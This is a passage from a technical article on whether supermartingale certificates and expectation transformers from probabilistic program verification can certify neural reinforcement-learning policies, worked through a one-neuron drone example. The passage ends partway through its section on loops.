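# Can Methods for Verifying Probabilistic Programs Certify Learned Policies?

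## A policy in its environment as a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also make random choices, such as flipping a coin or drawing a number from a bell curve. Two runs on the same input can end differently, so reasoning about the program requires a probability distribution over runs. Computer scientists have worked since the late 1970s on proving facts about such programs, for instance that a loop ends with probability 1, or that a variable stays under some limit in at least 99% of runs.

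A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves the policy by trial and error, the rule is usually a neural network. Developers want to use such networks for driving and for running energy systems, where a rare failure can cause serious damage. The policy's surroundings are partly random because of factors such as wind, sensor noise and other traffic. A trained policy acting in them behaves like a loop with random draws inside it, so proof methods for probabilistic programs might be able to certify it. Rewriting the policy as a program is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from having a neural network in the loop.

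### Markov decision processes and the closed loop

The usual model of a decision problem under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, and a rule P that gives the distribution of the next state for each state s and action a. Many applications add a reward or a cost for each step. The set of states may be finite, countable like the integers, or continuous like positions and speeds. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. If earlier history matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

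A deterministic policy π assigns one action π(s) to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns a distribution over actions. Once training is over and the weights stay fixed, no choices remain: from s, the next state simply follows the distribution P(· | s, π(s)). This single random process, policy and environment together, is the closed loop. (It assumes that the policy sees the whole state, which a robot with one camera does not.) As a program it looks like this:

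```
draw a starting state s
while s is not in the target:
    a := π(s)              # evaluate the network
    w := a random draw     # noise
    s := f(s, a, w)        # the environment moves
```

Here f is the dynamics function, the modeller's description of how the environment responds. This translation changes very little, because *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) already treats a probabilistic program as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Its state is the current location in the code plus the values of the variables. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) puts programs and control systems under one definition, and notes that programs typically have countably many states while control systems usually have a continuum.

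### A one-neuron example

Let the state be a single number x that starts at 10. The target is x ≤ 1, and states with x ≥ 20 are unsafe. One can picture x as a drone's distance from its landing pad. Each step is

x' = x − π(x) + w, with w = +2 or −2 at even odds,

and the policy is a network with one neuron:

π(x) = x/2 − ReLU(x/2 − 1).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. For x up to 2, the neuron outputs 0 and the action is x/2. Above 2, the neuron's output cancels the amount by which x/2 exceeds 1, so the action is 1. The policy is therefore π(x) = min(x/2, 1).

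From any x ≥ 2, the state rises by 1 or falls by 3, so a run that starts at 10 visits only integers. The loop stops at 1, 0 or −1. The integers from −1 upwards form what Abate and colleagues call a supporting invariant, a set that the closed loop never leaves. A proof about runs from 10 can therefore ignore every other state.

A worst-case analysis would reject this policy. If the noise came up +2 every time, x would climb forever and become unsafe after ten steps. Ten such draws in a row have a probability of only 1/1024, though, and the total risk is not much larger. Write h(x) for the probability of reaching 20 before the target. Then h(20) = 1, h is 0 in the target, and for the eighteen integers from 2 to 19

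h(x) = ½·h(x + 1) + ½·h(x − 3).

Solving these equations gives h(10) = 177/78,652, or about 0.00225, so roughly one run in 444 goes wrong. An exact answer is possible only because the states are few enough to list. With bell-curve noise, or a state of six real numbers, the states can't be listed, and the certifier has to look for a bound on h that doesn't require solving for it.

### Supermartingales

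The main tool is the expected value one step ahead. Let V be a function that assigns a number to every state. Its conditional expectation given the present state s, written E[V(s') | s], is the average of V over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In the example this is

E[V(x') | x] = ½·V(x − π(x) + 2) + ½·V(x − π(x) − 2).

For V(x) = x, the noise averages out and the expected next value is x − π(x), which is 9 when x = 10. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. (If the two are equal at every step, it is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.) Since π(x) is positive everywhere outside the target, x is a supermartingale while the loop runs.

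V(x) = x² satisfies the inequality only when x is at least 2.5. From 10, its expected next value is (121 + 49)/2 = 85, which is below 100, but from 2 it is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which is above 4. Someone who checked only 5, 10 and 15 would therefore have accepted a false claim. The certifier must show that the inequality holds at every state of the invariant, which becomes laborious when π is a large network and V may be one too.

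An inequality about one step can establish facts about runs of any length. If V is never negative and falls by at least ε on average at every step outside the target, then the loop reaches the target in at most V(s₀)/ε steps on average, where s₀ is the starting state, and therefore reaches it with probability 1. Safety proofs can instead use the fact that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A function V that supports a conclusion of this kind is called a certificate, and the exact conditions it must meet depend on the property. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the proof rule, which is the list of conditions, from the certificate, which is a function that meets them. Certificates are related to two older kinds of function. Ranking functions fall at each step of an ordinary program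 until it halts, and the Lyapunov functions of control theory are energy-like quantities that fall along every path and so establish stability.

### What one may want proved

Reaching the target with probability 1 corresponds to a program halting with probability 1, which the programs literature calls almost-sure termination. This does not guarantee that the expected time is finite. A fair walk that moves up or down by 1 reaches zero with probability 1, but its expected time to get there is infinite. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) therefore treats finite expected time as a separate and stronger property. The one-neuron loop has both properties because its average drift is a constant −1.

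A safety property requires the closed loop to stay out of the unsafe states with at least a threshold probability ρ. A drone that never takes off may satisfy this, so certifiers often want a reach-avoid property instead, which requires the loop to reach the target before it enters any unsafe state, again with probability at least ρ. In the example, from x = 10, the reach-avoid property holds for ρ = 0.99 and fails for ρ = 0.999. Whether it holds also depends on the starting state. From x = 15 the failure probability is 4.75%, about 21 times the probability from x = 10, so a certificate that does not specify its starting states is close to meaningless.

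Other questions concern averages, such as expected fuel or expected time. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes totals over a fixed number of steps, totals accumulated until the process reaches a goal, and the value at a given moment. A total with no limit on the number of steps is much harder to bound.

Systems that are meant to run forever need a richer language. Linear temporal logic combines statements about states with words like "always", "eventually" and "until", so an engineer can require a robot to return to its charger again and again. A standard construction turns such a formula into a finite automaton that runs alongside the closed loop. The requirement then becomes one or more conditions that if the run visits set A infinitely often, it also visits set B infinitely often. Abate and Ichtchenko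 illustrate this with a casino that lends money. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets on a fair coin while solvent and on a slightly unfavourable coin while in debt, with no limit on the debt. With probability 1 the gambler ends up permanently in debt, but may get out of debt many times first, and no finite stretch of play can show whether the debt is permanent.

### Proofs and test runs

The obvious alternative to a proof is to run the closed loop many times and count failures. Researchers call the disciplined form of this statistical model checking. It needs only a simulator, and the number of runs does not depend on the size of the network or the dimension of the state. One classical bound, due to Okamoto, requires

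k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs to estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of being wrong. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence that comes to about 1.84 million runs. This is trivial for the one-neuron example and probably out of the question for a physical robot. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, manages with fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

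Mistakes are more likely with smaller samples. Suppose a tester runs the example 100 times from x = 10 and sees no failures, which happens with probability about 0.80. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability then extends from 0 to 3.6%, which is sound but not very informative. The textbook Wald interval, which relies on the bell-curve approximation, shrinks to the single value 0 and excludes the true answer, despite its nominal 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues reviewed existing tools and found that many use unsound intervals of this sort, so a certifier who receives a statistical result should check which type of interval it uses.

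Even a correct interval describes only the conditions that the tester sampled. A million runs started from 10 give no direct estimate of the risk when starting from 15. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about neural policies in general. It notes that simulation is more flexible and scales better to nonlinear systems, but that its conclusions depend strongly on how well the samples cover the operating conditions. A proof covers every state in its stated set without sampling error, but like simulation, it is only as reliable as the model of the environment.

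A proved bound can be far from the true value. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan analyse a loop that adds up 500 random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. Their method proves that the sum lies between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. That interval extends almost eight standard deviations either side of the mean, so the true probability is practically 1. A few thousand simulated runs would give a better estimate. It seems sensible to simulate first, partly because simulation can show that a claim is false before anyone spends weeks trying to prove it.

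### Sound and complete proof rules

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, ask of any verification method whether it is sound, meaning that it derives only true statements, and whether it is complete, meaning that it can derive all of them. Certification is worthless without soundness, and even published rules can be unsound. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana give an explicit example on which an earlier rule by Chatterjee and colleagues for lower bounds on termination probability is incorrect as stated.

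Incompleteness is less dangerous but very common. The fair ±1 walk halts with probability 1, but Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan show that it has no certificate of the kind they search for, because no function of the state falls by a fixed amount on average at each step. If the coin is biased slightly towards the target, x itself becomes a certificate. So a failed search does not show that the policy is bad. The property may be false, but the proof rule may also be too weak, or the search may have missed an existing certificate.

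Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana closed much of this gap in 2024 with the first rules for almost-sure termination, and for bounds on termination probability, that are sound and complete relative to arithmetic. Relative completeness means that every true claim has a proof, provided one can settle the arithmetical statements that arise in it. Their rules cover discrete random choices such as coin flips, but they left sampling from continuous distributions open. In 2026, Abate and Ichtchenko extended completeness to the temporal-logic properties. Their completeness result is exact for properties that hold with probability 1 and holds to any desired accuracy for other probabilities. It also requires countably many states, so it applies to the one-neuron loop but not to a drone with real-valued position and Gaussian wind.

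Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Kaminski and Katoen (2015) proved in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* that deciding whether a program halts with probability 1 on a given input is Π⁰₂-complete. This is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on every input, and strictly harder than the ordinary halting problem. No algorithm can handle all cases, so practical tools are limited to restricted classes of programs.

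### From Kozen to automatic search

In papers from 1979 and 1981, Dexter Kozen defined the mathematical meaning of a probabilistic program as a map from a starting state to a distribution over final states. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen explain both this view and a step-by-step description of programs in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*. In 1983 and 1985, Kozen added the reverse direction, working back from a quantity measured at the end to its expected value at the start. In *Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (1984), Sharir, Pnueli and Hart treated the program as a discrete Markov process and gave a proof method that is sound and complete for programs that halt with probability 1.

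Kozen replaced the unspecified choices in Edsger Dijkstra's programming language with random ones, according to the thesis chapter *Probabilistic Computations*. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later restored the unspecified choices and kept the random ones. This matters for policies because an unspecified choice can represent an opponent or a disturbance whose odds nobody knows. Dijkstra's logic computes the starting states from which a condition is certain to hold when the program ends. *Developing and reasoning about probabilistic programs in pGCL* (McIver and Morgan, 2006) adapts this to compute expected values.

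Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan dropped unspecified choices but added real-valued variables with uniform, Gaussian or Poisson draws, which is much closer to what a control engineer needs. In one of their examples, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead and advances 1 unit per step, while a hare jumps between 0 and 10 units with probability one half and otherwise rests. The race can go on forever, but the tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 units on average at each step, which proves that the hare overtakes it with probability 1.

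They also automated part of the search. Their tool takes a linear formula with unknown coefficients and solves for values that make it a supermartingale. On eleven benchmark programs with 2 to 10 variables, every run took under 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The tool found no useful martingale or supermartingale for a model of an inverted pendulum under random disturbance, a standard control problem.

### A network inside the loop

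That tool requires every condition in the code to be a set of linear inequalities and every update to be linear plus a constant. The one-neuron policy fits because it is a single branch in which the action is x/2 if x ≤ 2 and 1 otherwise. In principle, any ReLU network in an environment with linear dynamics can be unfolded into branches in the same way, since each neuron is either on or off. But 64 neurons allow up to 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and although many of these never occur, working out which ones do also takes a lot of computation. If the environment is nonlinear, the unfolded code is nonlinear too.

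High-dimensional states are a separate difficulty, because a grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for a state of two numbers and a trillion for a state of six. Learned policies are also harder to interpret than handwritten programs. A programmer who writes a loop usually has some reason to believe that it ends, and the variable names and conditions give clues to that reason. Training produces thousands or millions of coefficients without such clues. Abate classes AI modules in engineered systems as fully black-box, known only through their inputs and outputs. A certifier who has the weights has more information than that, but a person can read little of it.

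Even the first step, deciding whether a network can output a forbidden action for some input in a given region, is NP-hard, so the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). In one comparison the survey reports, computing the exact set of unsafe inputs for an aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of that set in 12.8 seconds.

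Checking a policy one decision at a time can miss failures that develop over several steps. In the one-neuron example, every action outside the target pushes x downwards, so such a check would pass the policy at every state. Yet one run in 444 ends in the unsafe region, because the noise accumulates over several steps. The comparison table by Marzari and colleagues lists only three methods that analyse several steps, and more than a dozen that examine a single decision. They also found no standard benchmarks for the multi-step problem, which makes it hard to compare different groups' claims about scale.

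## Choosing the proof rule for the property

The proof rules below look only one step ahead, as a check of single decisions does, but each tracks a value V(s) whose expected changes a certifier can sum over a whole run. Different properties require different sums, so the certifier must choose the property before the rule. Every inequality below must hold at every state in a supporting invariant that contains the starting states.

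### Reaching the target with probability 1

A ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a function V that satisfies two conditions for some fixed ε > 0:

- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state;
- E[V(s') | s] ≤ V(s) − ε at every state outside the target.

To see why this is enough, let T be the step at which the run first enters the target. Summing the expected decreases over the first n steps, or up to T if the run arrives sooner, gives

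E[V at step min(n, T)] ≤ V(s₀) − ε · E[min(n, T)].

The left side cannot be negative, so E[min(n, T)] is at most V(s₀)/ε for every n, and E[T] has the same bound. Since E[T] is finite, the run arrives with probability 1.

In the one-neuron example, ignoring the unsafe set for now, V(x) = x + 1.5 is an RSM. The policy lowers x by min(x/2, 1), which is more than 0.5 for every real x above 1, and no step from such a state lands below −1.5. With ε = 0.5, the expected time from 10 is at most 11.5/0.5 = 23 steps. Runs from 10 visit only integers, and on the integers from −1 upwards V(x) = x + 1 works with ε = 1, which lowers the bound to 11. Since x falls by exactly 1 per step on average and the run ends at 1, 0 or −1, the true expected time is between 9 and 11 steps, at about 9.79. The first certificate gives a weaker bound but covers every real-valued starting point.

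An RSM exists whenever the expected time is finite, provided the model has no opponent making free choices. Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs*, show that the expected time, as a function of the starting state, itself satisfies the RSM conditions with ε = 1. It is the smallest function that does, so every other RSM with ε = 1 gives an upper bound on the expected time. With an opponent, the expected time may be finite against each strategy the opponent could follow and still have no upper limit across all of them, in which case no RSM exists.

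### Staying out of a bad set

An RSM gives no bound on the risk along the way. For that, the certifier needs a nonnegative function V with

- V(s) ≥ 1 at every bad state;
- E[V(s') | s] ≤ V(s) at every other state.

The probability of ever reaching a bad state from s₀ is then at most V(s₀). To prove this, we freeze the run as soon as it enters the bad set. The expected value of V still never rises, so after n steps it is at most V(s₀). This expected value is also at least the probability that the run has entered the bad set by then, because V is at least 1 there and nonnegative elsewhere. Letting n go to infinity gives the claim. Control engineers call such a V a stochastic barrier function.

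An alternative rule, based on drift, requires V to be negative at the start and nonnegative in the bad set, to fall by at least ε on average at each step, and to change by only a limited amount in any one step. In the example, let V(x) = x − 20 on the integers, and let the walk continue with the same steps after it reaches the target, which can only add risk. V starts at −10, falls by 1 on average and changes by at most 3. The bound that Takisaka and colleagues quote for this rule, from Azuma's inequality, is about 15, so it proves only that the failure probability is below 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a sharper formula, exp(8εη/M²), where η is the starting value of V and M is the width of an interval that contains every one-step change. Here M = 4 and the bound is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. Judging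 a certificate of this kind therefore requires knowing which inequality was used to derive the probability bound.

In theory the nonnegative rule is better because it is complete, since the true probability of reaching the bad set satisfies its conditions. The drift rule is incomplete. Takisaka and colleagues give a small program that fails half the time, and no drift certificate can prove even that its failure probability is below 1. In their experiments, however, neither rule always did better. On a benchmark with a true probability of 0.116, their tool found a nonnegative certificate that proved an upper bound of 0.505, while the drift rule proved only that the probability was below 1. On another, with a true probability of 0.333, the drift rule again proved only that the probability was below 1, but the tool got no bound from the nonnegative rule.

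### Reaching the target before anything goes wrong

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, do both jobs with one function, the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). For a threshold probability ρ below 1, V has to meet four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(s) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V(s) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state;
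- for some fixed ε > 0, E[V(s') | s] ≤ V(s) − ε at every state outside the target where V(s) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ).

The soundness proof reuses the previous two arguments. Until the run enters the target or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ), V falls by ε on average at each step, so one of the two happens with probability 1. V starts at 1 or less, so it reaches 1/(1 − ρ) first with probability at most 1 − ρ. So with probability at least ρ, the run enters the target without first meeting an unsafe state, because V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. The fourth condition leaves out states where V is above 1/(1 − ρ), so the certifier need not check the policy in states that the proof already counts as failures.

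For the one-neuron policy, V(x) = exp(0.25(x − 10)) is a RASM. It equals 1 at the starting state and e^2.5, about 12.2, at the edge of the unsafe set, so 1/(1 − ρ) = e^2.5 and

ρ = 1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.918.

We still have to check the expected decrease. For any x ≥ 2, the expected next value is ½(e^0.25 + e^(−0.75)) ≈ 0.878 times the current one. Between 1 and 2, the policy acts more weakly, and this factor rises to 0.995 as x approaches 1, which is still below 1. The condition holds everywhere with ε = 0.0005.

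The true success probability is 0.99775, so this certificate overstates the risk by a factor of about 36. A steeper exponential would give a better bound, but for coefficients above roughly 0.26 the decrease condition fails near x = 1. The run from 10 never visits those states, because it moves only between integers. On the integer invariant the coefficient can be as high as 0.609, and choosing 0.6 gives ρ = 1 − e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.9975. A one-line argument about which states the loop can reach therefore cuts the proved failure probability from 8.2% to 0.25%, so in this example the supporting invariant matters far more than a clever choice of V.

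Žikelić and colleagues exclude ρ = 1 unless the unsafe set is empty, because 1/(1 − ρ) is then undefined. A certifier who believes that the policy can never reach an unsafe state should instead look for a supporting invariant that contains none, and prove arrival with an RSM. With an empty unsafe set the RASM conditions reduce to those of an RSM, and with an empty target and ε = 0 they reduce to those of a stochastic barrier function. (Logarithmic RASMs, which work with log V, help when V is a neural network.)

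### Splitting the job with a stochastic invariant

A stochastic invariant is a set I for which the certifier can bound the probability that the closed loop ever leaves it. The certifier proves the bound with a function V₀ that satisfies the nonnegative safety rule, with everything outside I as the bad set. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) show in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* that if almost every run that stays in I has the desired property, then the property holds with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀). The theorem applies to any property that does not depend on any finite initial part of the run. Reaching a target qualifies if the run stays in the target once it gets there.

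Their example is a gambler's walk that rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and falls by 1 with probability 0.49. The target is 0 and the walk starts at 10, so it tends to drift away from the target and reaches it with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.6703. There is no unsafe set, since a run fails only by wandering off forever, and the certifier has to decide where to give up on it. For I = {0, …, y − 1}, the certificate consists of

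V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)ʸ) and V₁(x) = y − x.

V₀ bounds the chance of leaving I. V₁ is a ranking function because it falls by 0.02 on average at each step, but it falls as the walk climbs away from the target. It therefore shows only that a run cannot stay between 0 and y forever. If we count a run as failed when it reaches y, the proof gives a lower bound on the success probability of about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200, but no finite y gives the exact probability.

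Two functions are often easier to find than one, because each has to meet only its own conditions. In the one-neuron example, V₀(x) = 1.839^(x − 20) can bound the risk and V₁(x) = x + 1 can prove arrival. V₀ no longer has to fall by a fixed amount, so it can be almost as steep as the safety condition allows. The table lists the bounds so far on the probability of entering the unsafe set from x = 10.

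| Rule | Function | States covered | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASM | exp(0.25(x − 10)) | reals from −1.5 | 0.082 |
| Drift rule | x − 20 | integers from −1 | 0.0067 |
| RASM | exp(0.6(x − 10)) | integers from −1 | 0.0025 |
| Stochastic invariant and RSM | 1.839^(x − 20) and x + 1 | integers from −1 | 0.00226 |
| Exact solution | | integers from −1 | 0.00225 |

For plain reach-avoid problems, the choice between a RASM and a split certificate is mostly a matter of convenience. The split matters more for richer properties, because the certifier can keep V₀ and replace V₁ with a certificate for almost any long-run property.

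### Tasks with stages

Some loops make progress on several scales at once. Suppose a delivery robot has a few parcels left, and after each delivery a dispatcher picks the next address, at any distance. The remaining distance falls during a trip but can jump by any amount between trips, so no weighted sum of parcels and distance with fixed weights always falls on average.

The lexicographic RSM in *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) handles this case by replacing V with a list of nonnegative functions V₁, …, Vₙ. At every state outside the target, some Vⱼ must fall by at least ε in expectation, and none of the functions before it may rise in expectation. The functions after Vⱼ may rise by any amount. For the robot, V₁ is the number of parcels and V₂ is the remaining distance.

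Their proof that such a run arrives with probability 1 goes by contradiction. Suppose that the run goes on forever with positive probability, and let j be the smallest index whose function has to fall infinitely often. From some moment on, Vⱼ never rises in expectation and falls by ε again and again, so its expected value would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. (The full proof needs more care, because nobody can tell at any finite time which runs will go on forever.)

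Unlike an RSM, a lexicographic certificate does not imply a finite expected time. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that starts with x = 1, doubles x for as long as a fair coin comes up heads, then counts x down to zero. The expected value of x when the countdown starts is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + …. Every term equals ½, so the sum is infinite, and so is the expected running time. No RSM can therefore exist, but a list of two linear functions proves that the program halts with probability 1. Lexicographic certificates are also useful for programs that do have an RSM, because the RSM may be complicated where a list of simple functions is enough, and a computer finds simple functions more easily.

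### The symmetric random walk

The fair ±1 random walk reaches 0 with probability 1, but its expected time to do so is infinite, so it has no ranking supermartingale (RSM). If a policy outputs zero over a wide range of states, the system follows a similar walk there.

A lexicographic RSM does not help either. V₁ must never rise on average, so for a fair walk its graph can only bend downwards. A nonnegative function on the positive integers can bend downwards by only a limited total amount, so V₁ can fall by ε on average at only finitely many states. Beyond the last of these, the same argument applies to V₂, and so on. A finite list of functions therefore covers only finitely many of the walk's infinitely many states.

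Two rules from the programs literature cover it. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's rule separates the two tasks that an RSM combines. It uses a nonnegative supermartingale W, which is zero exactly in the target and whose expected value need not fall, and a function U with whole-number values. For every level r, U must be bounded above on the states where W ≤ r. From each of those states outside the target, U must also fall with at least some fixed positive probability, which may depend on r. For the walk, W(x) = U(x) = x works, because x falls with probability ½ at every step.

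The rule is sound because W exceeds r with probability at most W(s₀)/r, and a run on which W stays at or below r reaches the target with probability 1. While W is at most r, U is bounded above, so a long enough streak of decreases in U brings the run to the target. At every step, such a streak starts with at least some fixed positive probability, and a run that stayed at or below r forever would have infinitely many chances to start one. With r = 1000, this argument shows that the walk from x = 10 reaches 0 with probability at least 0.99. Since r can be arbitrarily large, the probability must be 1.

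McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and Katoen published the other rule in 2018. It needs only W, but from a state where W = r, W must fall by at least d(r) with probability at least p(r). Both d and p must be positive functions that never increase with r. For the walk, d = 1 and p = ½.

These rules matter more for theory than for most policy certification. A guarantee that a drone will land with probability 1 is of little use to its operator if the expected landing time is infinite. If the search for an RSM fails because the drift vanishes somewhere, fixing the policy is probably better than proving the weaker property.

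### Requirements that never end

A requirement with no final target, such as returning to a charger again and again, comes down to pairs of sets (A, B), known as Streett pairs: a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale for one pair is a nonnegative function V with constants ε > 0 and M > 0 such that E[V(s') | s] is at most

- V(s) − ε if s is in A but not in B;
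- V(s) + M if s is in B;
- V(s) at every other state.

On average, each visit to B raises V by at most M, and each visit to A outside B lowers it by at least ε. The expected number of visits to A outside B before the k-th visit to B is therefore at most (V(s₀) + (k − 1)M)/ε. This bound is finite for every k, so with probability 1, a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. A requirement with several pairs needs one such function for each pair. Henzinger and colleagues credit the older special case, in which A contains every state, to Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan.

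Suppose that the drone in the running example goes back to x = 10 after every landing. If we ignore the unsafe set, then with B as the landing states and A as all states, V(x) = x + 1 is a Streett supermartingale with ε = 1 and M = 11. The drone therefore lands infinitely often, and its flights take at most 11 steps on average. The result changes if we also require that x never reach 20. Each flight fails this requirement with probability 0.00225, independently of the others, so the probability of no failures falls to one half after 308 flights and tends to zero. The combined requirement therefore has probability 0, and no certificate exists for any positive ρ. A policy with a fixed risk per task can meet a probability threshold only over a limited number of tasks, and the specification should state that number.

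Two groups extended these certificates in 2025 to requirements that hold with some probability below 1. Abate and colleagues impose the Streett conditions only inside a stochastic invariant, whose V₀ gives the probability. Henzinger and colleagues define their certificate on the closed loop combined with an automaton that tracks the requirement. Its safety part follows the drift rule and bounds the chance of entering an automaton state from which the requirement can no longer be met. Its liveness part falls by a fixed amount on average except at accepting states, where it may rise by a limited amount. Where the automaton has a choice of moves, both parts must be valid for the same one. Since the drift rule is incomplete, this certificate probably fails for some systems that the nonnegative version of the safety part would cover.

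### Completeness, and what it leaves open

For the basic properties, the expected arrival time and the probability of reaching the unsafe set are themselves certificates. If the expected time to reach either the target or the unsafe set is bounded over all starting points, adding a small multiple of that time to the failure probability and rescaling also gives a RASM for every ρ below the true success probability. The one caveat is technical: a RASM requires V to be continuous, which this construction does not guarantee.

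Temporal-logic properties, called ω-regular in the literature, took longer to handle. Abate and colleagues proved in 2025 that for every ε > 0 there is a stochastic invariant where almost every run that stays inside it satisfies the property. The probability of staying inside is within ε of the probability that the property holds, and for systems with finitely many states the two can be equal. But this makes the combined rule complete only if the rule for the probability-1 part is complete, and at the time no complete rule for that part used ordinary number-valued functions.

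In the lending casino, the gambler is solvent only finitely often with probability 1, but no Streett supermartingale can prove this. Here A is the set of solvent states and B is empty, so a Streett supermartingale would bound the expected number of solvent steps by V(s₀)/ε. The gambler plays a fair walk while solvent, however, so the expected time until the first debt is already infinite.

Abate and Ichtchenko closed the gap in 2026 by adding, for each pair, an absorbing region J inside the invariant and outside A. The certifier has to show that

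- from every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some number below 1;
- from every state in the invariant, the run reaches B or J, or leaves the invariant, with probability 1.

A run that stays in the invariant and visits B only finitely often must keep entering J. Each time it enters J, it has at least a fixed positive chance of never visiting A again, so with probability 1 it eventually stops visiting A. The first condition is a safety problem, and the second is a reaching problem, which either of the two rules for the symmetric walk can handle. In the casino, J is the set of debt states. If the coin in debt wins with probability 0.49, a gambler who owes one dollar becomes solvent with probability 0.98/1.02, or about 0.961, and a gambler who owes more is less likely to recover. The reaching part uses W(s) = U(s) = max(s + 1, 0), where s is the gambler's wealth,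 as for the fair walk.

This completeness result does not cover continuous state spaces. The decomposition is valid on general state spaces, so the only missing piece is a complete rule for proving that a set is reached with probability 1. An RSM is enough if the expected time to reach the set is finite from every state in the invariant, even with real-valued variables. The open cases have continuous states and infinite expected times, and an engineer would rarely accept an infinite expected time anyway.

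The larger problem is that the existence proofs give no usable formula. Abate and Ichtchenko define J as the states from which the run returns to A with probability at most one half, and their invariant consists of the states from which the property holds with at least a certain probability. Computing these sets is at least as hard as answering the original question. The proofs also give no limit on the degree of a polynomial certificate or the size of a neural one, and Abate and Ichtchenko leave automating their new rules to future work. An earlier complete rule, by Kura and Unno, lets the certificate assign a whole distribution to each state, which makes the certificate even harder to find automatically.

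Tools therefore search only among functions of a restricted shape, and under that restriction the proof rule is no longer complete. In the one-neuron example, the exact failure probability h(x) is a valid safety certificate. A search limited to linear functions on the integers from −1 upwards would find nothing better than V(x) = (x + 1)/21. This gives an upper bound of 11/21, or about 0.52, on the failure probability from x = 10, where the true value is 0.00225.

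## Computing expected outcomes backwards through the program

Every certificate so far depends on the expected value of V after one pass through the loop. For the one-neuron policy, this takes a line of algebra, but real control code has branches, several random draws and special cases that make the average easy to get wrong. Expectation transformers compute this expected value mechanically, one statement at a time, starting from the end of the program. They also handle whole loops, where the rules for risk and for arrival time are two uses of the same induction rule.

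### The rules for one pass

For a program C and a function f that assigns a nonnegative number to each program state, the weakest preexpectation wp[C](f) gives the expected final value of f from each starting state, counting runs that never finish as 0. If f is 1 on some set of states and 0 elsewhere, wp[C](f) is the probability that C finishes in that set. Below, [B] is 1 in states where condition B holds and 0 elsewhere.

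The rules go back to Kozen and to McIver and Morgan. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, state them as follows:

| Program | Weakest preexpectation of f |
|---|---|
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| C₁; C₂ | wp[C₁](wp[C₂](f)) |
| C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p·wp[C₁](f) + (1 − p)·wp[C₂](f) |
| if B then C₁ else C₂ | [B]·wp[C₁](f) + [not B]·wp[C₂](f) |

If an opponent makes the choice, the certifier takes the larger value for an upper bound and the smaller one for a lower bound.

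Take f = x² and the body of the one-neuron loop, last statement first:

- x := x − a + w turns x² into (x − a + w)²;
- the draw w = ±2 turns that into ½(x − a + 2)² + ½(x − a − 2)², which is (x − a)² + 4;
- a := π(x) turns that into (x − π(x))² + 4.

At x = 10 the result is 85, as in the direct calculation earlier.

### Loops as least fixed points

A loop "while B do C" either stops now, and the result is f, or makes one pass and then faces the same loop again. Its weakest preexpectation X therefore satisfies X = Φ(X), where

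Φ(X) = [not B]·f + [B]·wp[C](X).

This equation can have many solutions, and the correct one is the smallest, called the least fixed point. Suppose a drone hovers forever and f = 1, so that X is the probability that the loop ends. The state never changes, so every function X satisfies Φ(X) = X. The true probability is 0, which is the smallest solution.

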